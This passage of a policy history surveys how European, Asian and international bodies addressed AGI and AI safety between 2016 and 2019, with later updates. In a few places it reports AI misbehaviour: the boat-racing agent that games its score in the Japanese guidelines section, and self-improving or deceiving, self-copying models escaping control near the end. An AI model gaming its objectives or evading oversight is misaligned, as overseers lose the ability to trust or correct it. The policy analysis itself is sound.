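### The disputed passage on longer-term concerns

A section of the draft guidelines on critical concerns covered identifying people without their consent, AI systems passed off as human, the scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". The experts wrote that they had not agreed on how worrying these areas were, and asked the public for comments. They called the part on longer-term concerns especially controversial.

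In that part, the experts noted that all existing AI was specialised and depended on skilled people to specify its targets. They then gave three examples of what might come later: machines with conscious experience, machines that act as moral agents, and an AGI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. They called such scenarios speculative and probably very unlikely from the viewpoint of 2018, but thought the harm could be great. They therefore advised keeping the scenarios in view and spending money to reduce uncertainty about them.

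This is an argument from expected harm, and it is stronger than the one the White House used. The White House had reasoned that AGI should have little effect on policy because it was distant. The experts agreed that it was distant but argued that a small chance of very great harm can justify spending a modest amount on some work now. They didn't say how much to spend or who should do the work. They also grouped together three examples that raise different concerns. A conscious machine raises the question of what people owe to it, while a self-improving AGI could be dangerous without being conscious.

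The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. The passage survived in a shorter and vaguer form:

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of long-term concerns | In the main text | In a footnote |
| View of the examples | Speculative, with a small probability and possibly great harm | Some members consider them real concerns and many others think them unrealistic |
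| Advice | Keep them in view and spend money on reducing uncertainty | Keep them in view and assess them regularly |

The move to a footnote made AGI easier to miss, and anyone who read only the main text would not learn what the long-term concerns were. The footnote was more open about the disagreement than the White House's reference to a "consensus" of private-sector experts. Regular assessments could also have been useful if somebody had carried them out. They would have resembled the American plan to watch for milestones, except that the guidelines, unlike the American plan, did not name a group of officials to do the work.

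The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, publicly criticised the result. His task had been to help draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, and he had wanted them to include AI that people can no longer understand or control. He wrote that members from industry, and others who wanted a positive vision, had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". "Critical concerns" replaced it. Companies had a fair reason to resist an absolute ban on systems that people cannot understand, since it could have covered ordinary neural networks. A ban only on systems beyond human control would have been narrower, but someone would have had to work out how to test for that.

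### France and Germany

France's main document on AI in this period was a March 2018 report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, which the prime minister had commissioned. It concentrated on health, transport, the environment and defence. Villani called for research on explaining the decisions of neural networks, and for a national committee on the ethics of digital technology and AI. The research would also have been useful for AGI, because explanations could help people notice when a system is pursuing the wrong goal. The report was only advisory, but President Emmanuel Macron responded the same week with a plan to spend €1.5 billion on AI by 2022.

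Germany's federal government adopted its AI strategy in November 2018 and planned to spend about €3 billion on it by 2025. The strategy distinguishes "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intellectual abilities, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems. The government based its strategy on weak AI. The House of Lords committee had made the same choice, but it mattered more in Germany because a government strategy, unlike a parliamentary report, directs ministries and money.

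The German distinction also leaves out systems that do more than solve specific problems but cannot match a person. The definitions in the American FUTURE of AI Act have the same gap.

### Who had to do anything

Almost all of these documents only advised somebody, and none of them gave an AI developer a duty concerning AGI.

| Document | Who issued it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics and AI report, 2016 | House of Commons committee | Advice to the government |
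| Hall and Pesenti review, 2017 | Reviewers appointed by the government | Advice to the government |
| Civil law rules on robotics, 2017 | European Parliament | Request to the Commission |
| Villani report, 2018 | Mission appointed by the prime minister | Advice to the government |
| AI in the UK, 2018 | House of Lords committee | Advice to the government |
| AI strategy, April 2018 | European Commission | Plan for the EU, with no duties for developers |
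| AI strategy, November 2018 | German government | Plan for ministries and spending |
| Ethics guidelines, 2018–19 | Experts appointed by the Commission | Voluntary |
| General Data Protection Regulation, in force from May 2018 | European Union | Binding law |

The General Data Protection Regulation, which many people at the time called a regulation of AI, protects individuals when organisations process their personal data. Its best-known rule on AI covers decisions that a machine alone makes about a person. A company could obey the whole regulation and still build an AGI with a badly written goal, because the regulation does not address how capable a system is or whether anyone can control it.

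On the five tests, Europe had come about as far as the United States on paper but had assigned less of the work.

| Test | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define AGI | The White House did, in 2016 | The Lords committee did, in 2018 | The Commission's experts did, in 2018 |
| Watch for it | An existing group of officials was to follow milestones | A Commons committee proposed a commission on AI | Parliament proposed an agency to monitor uses of robots |
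| Fund safety research | Four long-term aims, with no budget | Witnesses asked for basic research on controlling systems that learn | Parliament asked for research on long-term risks |
| Regulate it | No rule | No rule, but a proposal for advice on limits | No rule, but a demand for human control at all times |
| Coordinate on it | Talks on AI in general | A Lords proposal for a summit on AI in general | Proposals for common European rules on robots |

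The United States was most clearly ahead of Europe in monitoring for AGI. The White House assigned the job to an existing body, though it is unclear whether that body ever did it, while the British commission and the European agency would have had to be created first. European legislators were willing to consider bolder ideas. A British committee raised the possibility of limiting AI's progress, and a draft before the European Parliament mentioned the survival of the human species, while the White House was advising that such concerns should have little effect on policy. The governments and committees that had to act on these two ideas adopted neither.

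## What did China, Japan, South Korea and international bodies say about AGI?

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national AI plan on 20 July 2017. The term AGI does not appear in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), an English version of the whole plan, but the plan's research agenda includes intelligence that matches or exceeds the human level. The State Council also wanted officials to supervise AI from the design stage onwards, which the White House had not proposed.

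### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

| By | Place in the world | Output of the core AI industry | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | 400 billion yuan | First AI laws, and an ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

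The 2030 target for the core industry was worth about $150 billion at the time. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites an estimate that the industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. To meet the 2020 target, it would have had to more than double every year for three years. After that, growth of a little over 20 percent a year would be enough to meet the 2030 target.

Unlike the economic targets, such as industry output of 400 billion yuan by 2025, the safety targets have no numbers, and an official that year would have no agreed way to check whether China could "control" AI.

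### Human-level intelligence as a research aim

One of the plan's research fields is "hybrid enhanced intelligence", in which learning and reflection should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This may not mean AGI, because research in this field keeps a person in the loop, and the intelligence may be that of a person and a machine working together. For example, a doctor with a good diagnostic program may outperform any doctor alone, even if the program could not do the rest of the doctor's job.

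Other State Council aims were closer to AGI. It wanted machine learning that generalises well and learns from few examples, and brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning. Narrow systems lacked these abilities, and the White House had listed transfer learning, a form of generalisation, as a possible sign that AGI was approaching. China was therefore funding research that could lead to AGI without making AGI an official goal, much as the United States was doing through DARPA's AI Next programme.

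### Safety, security and control

The State Council wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. It called for early warning of security problems, emergency plans, and tests that would consider a system's complexity, its risks and how easily people could interpret it. Supervisors would oversee algorithms from design to use, and designers would be accountable for their work. This supervision would cover an AGI still in the laboratory, unlike the European Parliament's proposed safety evaluations.

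The key words are ambiguous, however. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and in Chinese technology policy "secure and controllable" often means not dependent on foreign suppliers. A "controllable" AI system might therefore be one that obeys its operators, or one that no foreign company can switch off. Only the first meaning has much to do with AGI safety.

The State Council's plan is concerned with jobs in the near term and mainly with "social ethics" in the long term. Its promise to study "robot alienation" with other countries is the closest it comes to safety researchers' main worry, which is losing control of machines. In Marxist theory, people are alienated when something they have made becomes a power over them, which fits that worry rather well. But the State Council did not define the phrase, which could also refer to the effect of robots on human relationships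 or work.

### How the plan was meant to work

Ding, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that outsiders wrongly saw the plan as a single programme run from the top. The central government mostly signalled what it wanted. Ministries, cities and companies pursued their own interests, and some had started earlier. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared.

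In November 2017 the government also chose Baidu to lead in self-driving cars, Alibaba in smart cities, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlyTek in voice technology. In December the industry ministry issued its own action plan for 2018 to 2020, which Triolo and Kania translated into English in *Translation*. Ministries competed for control of AI policy, and 15 offices eventually had a role in carrying out the State Council's plan.

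This arrangement was probably better for growth than for safety, because a city that wants an AI industry has a reason to fund companies and little reason to slow them down. The plan makes an office in the science ministry responsible for advancing the whole programme, but its section on safety supervision doesn't name a regulator.

Two professors who had advised on the plan said AlphaGo's victory over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 was a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, comparing it to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. American policy may also have influenced the plan. According to Ding, some analysts saw similarities between the plan and the Obama administration's reports on AI. The plan did not include the reports' definition of AGI or their milestones.

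### The Chinese debate about safety

Ding rejects the idea that nobody in China was discussing AI safety. In November 2017, researchers from Tencent and a government institute published a book that examined the Asilomar Principles in detail. They called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, probably an allusion to the spell that restrains the Monkey King in a classic Chinese novel. At the book's launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI rather than worry too much about it. Another speaker wanted scholars to deal with legal problems before they arose.

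Few Chinese researchers took part in Western discussions. Only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference worked at a Chinese institution, and none of the 37 researchers whom the Future of Life Institute had funded to study AI safety did. These figures show little contact with the institute, an American organisation, and its network, but they are weaker evidence of how worried Chinese researchers were.

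### Investment in South Korea and Japan after AlphaGo

On 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee in Seoul, the South Korean government responded by announcing that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI research over five years. Everitt and colleagues report that South Korea and Japan both started large investment programmes in response to AlphaGo and to China's activity, and that these involved closer cooperation between government, industry and universities.

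Japan's national AI research effort began before the AlphaGo match, though the match may have made it more urgent. Tsujii, the director of Japan's Artificial Intelligence Research Center, dates that centre to May 2015, ten months before the match. A second national centre opened in April 2016, probably too soon for the match to have inspired it. That month, the prime minister gave instructions that led to a Strategic Council for AI Technology. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report*, the council came to manage five research agencies under three ministries.

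As with American and European spending, these totals do not show how much of the money, if any, went to research on AGI.

### Japan's draft guidelines

Japan addressed AGI more directly in draft guidelines for developers. The Conference toward AI Network Society, an advisory group hosted by Japan's communications ministry, published its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* on 28 July 2017, eight days after China released its plan. The guidelines contain nine principles, including transparency, controllability, safety, security and privacy.

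The Japanese group's definition of AI is meant mainly for narrow AI already in use, according to a footnote. But it could also cover AGI if the system can change its own outputs or programs by learning or other means. Almost any AGI would meet that condition. The group wrote one set of principles for both, unlike the German government and the House of Lords committee, which had put AGI aside to concentrate on narrow AI.

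The group may have thought of AGI because some of its members worked on it. One was Hiroshi Yamakawa, who ran a company's AI laboratory and led a non-profit initiative to build AGI modelled on the brain.

The principle of controllability calls for developers to verify and validate a system before release. Verification confirms that the system is formally consistent, and validation confirms that it does what people actually need. A system with a badly written goal can pass the first check and fail the second. OpenAI's boat-racing agent, for example, would pass verification because it maximised its score as specified, but would fail validation because it could not race.

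Another footnote gives reward hacking as an example of what developers should look for and cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The White House had cited the same paper, but the Japanese group went further and made one of the paper's problems part of a principle for developers. The group suggested testing systems in a sealed laboratory or "sandbox" and making sure that people could shut a system down, repair it or cut it off from networks. "Other trustworthy AI systems" could help with supervision, but developers would then have to establish that those systems were trustworthy.

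The principle of safety is less relevant to AGI because it concerns harm to life, body or property through "actuators or other devices", such as robot arms. The suggested remedies include limiting the energy of moving parts and adding automatic brakes. These would help with a factory robot, but not with a program that did damage by writing software or persuading people.

The guidelines are voluntary, and the group stressed that countries should not treat them as a basis for regulation. They also exclude work in closed spaces such as secure laboratories, partly out of respect for academic freedom, so an AGI could become dangerously capable before the guidelines applied to it. The exemption is reasonable as long as the laboratory can contain the system, but that becomes harder to judge as systems grow more capable.

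In July 2018 the group added the *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) for the people and companies that use AI, because a system that keeps learning may change after its developer releases it.

### The talk of an AI race

On 1 September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", as the Washington think tank CNAS translates it in *Killer Apps* (2019). Everitt and colleagues use the milder "the leader in the world", but the Russian word means a ruler or master. Putin also said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead, so his remarks as a whole were less threatening than the famous sentence suggests.

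Putin's remark came six weeks after China announced its 2030 target, and many commentators treated the two as evidence of a race. Ding estimated that China had only about half the AI capability of the United States, scoring 17 points to 33 on an index that gave equal weight to hardware, data, research and companies. China led only in data, which Ding measured by the number of mobile phone users. By these figures, data would have to count about five times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to score equally. Ding called the index a first attempt, and the number of phone users is a crude measure of useful data.

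Americans responded to China's plan with calls for a national strategy and some restrictions on trade. In September 2017 the White House stopped a Chinese state-backed fund from buying an American chip company. That November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, urged the government to produce its own plan. Defense One (2018) noted in April that the United States still had no strategy. The government launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019.

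In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that even talking about AI development as a race could be dangerous. Like a real race, such talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate, and considered how researchers could help.

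Talk alone could have this effect even if neither side had planned to hurry. Suppose two governments each intend to spend six months testing a powerful system. If each comes to believe the other is racing, both may shorten their tests for fear of falling behind. Each will then see the other's haste as proof that it was right. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity between teams has a similar effect.

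Others thought that competition was real and would continue whatever people called it. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races, involving many countries and sometimes armed groups, rather than a single contest between the United States and China. AI is software with many uses, so civilian and military work are hard to separate. Governments would also want a share of AI's large economic gains even if nobody talked about a race. Ding cites one forecast that AI would raise China's national income by as much as 26 percent.

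Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as competition between companies for a small number of skilled researchers and China's ambition to lead. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether "race" was a useful word than about whether countries were competing.

"Race" was a poor word for most AI in 2018. A race has a finish line and a winner, but several countries can use AI to read medical scans, and each benefits even if another did it first. AGI might be different. If it led to an intelligence explosion, the first country to build it could gain a lead that no other country could close. Putin's sentence makes most sense if it is about something like that, but governments' published plans mainly covered industries, research and ordinary military uses. People who spoke of a race applied the possible stakes of AGI to a competition over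 narrow AI, without the warnings about control that usually accompanied discussion of AGI.

More careful language had no downside and would have made talks on cooperation easier to start. But to cooperate, governments would still have needed a way to check one another's promises.

The argument continued after 2018. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", while Arbel and Tokson argued in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the supposed race with China was not a race and was not worth running.

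### The G7 and the OECD

Japan wanted the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, to develop common principles for AI. When Japan hosted the group's communications ministers in April 2016, its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications offered a first list in *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The ministers agreed to continue the discussion with help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy.

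Japan contributed its 2017 guidelines to these talks, which gave AGI and reward hacking a route into international policy, though only through footnotes. Tsuchiya (2018) reports that the G7 ministers met in Turin in September 2017 and adopted a declaration calling for "human centric AI". The following month, the OECD and Japan's communications ministry held a conference on AI policy in Paris.

In June 2018 the G7's leaders endorsed a common vision for AI that dealt with growth, jobs and public trust. The OECD brought together a group of experts that year to draft AI principles, which its member countries adopted in May 2019. Under the principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle. This wording applies to all AI systems, which would include an AGI, but the principles are not legally binding.

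In December 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel could have given governments a shared view of how close AGI was, but it did not yet exist.

### The United Nations

In October 2015 the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, helped hold a meeting at UN headquarters in New York where Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark spoke to diplomats about the dangers of advanced AI. UNICRI later set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague, whose work in 2018 included a meeting with Interpol about how police could use AI. The centre could inform governments and bring them together, but it had no authority over developers.

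The UN's most formal talks on AI were about autonomous weapons. Countries had discussed these weapons informally in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts first met in November 2017. In August 2018 the experts agreed on a list of possible principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The group worked by consensus, so a single country could block a treaty.

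In a paper for the April 2018 talks on lethal autonomous weapons, China proposed five features that would define such a weapon. Two of them came close to the worry about AGI, because a general system that escaped control might have both. Nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and it could learn by itself and extend its abilities beyond what people expected. But a weapon needed all five features to meet the definition, and few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop. A ban based on this definition would therefore have left countries free to build nearly every autonomous weapon they were likely to want.

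### What changed by November 2026

China's official language on these dangers later became much plainer. China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, recognising that the most advanced AI might pose control problems (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). In 2024 a Chinese standards committee told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

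In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight.
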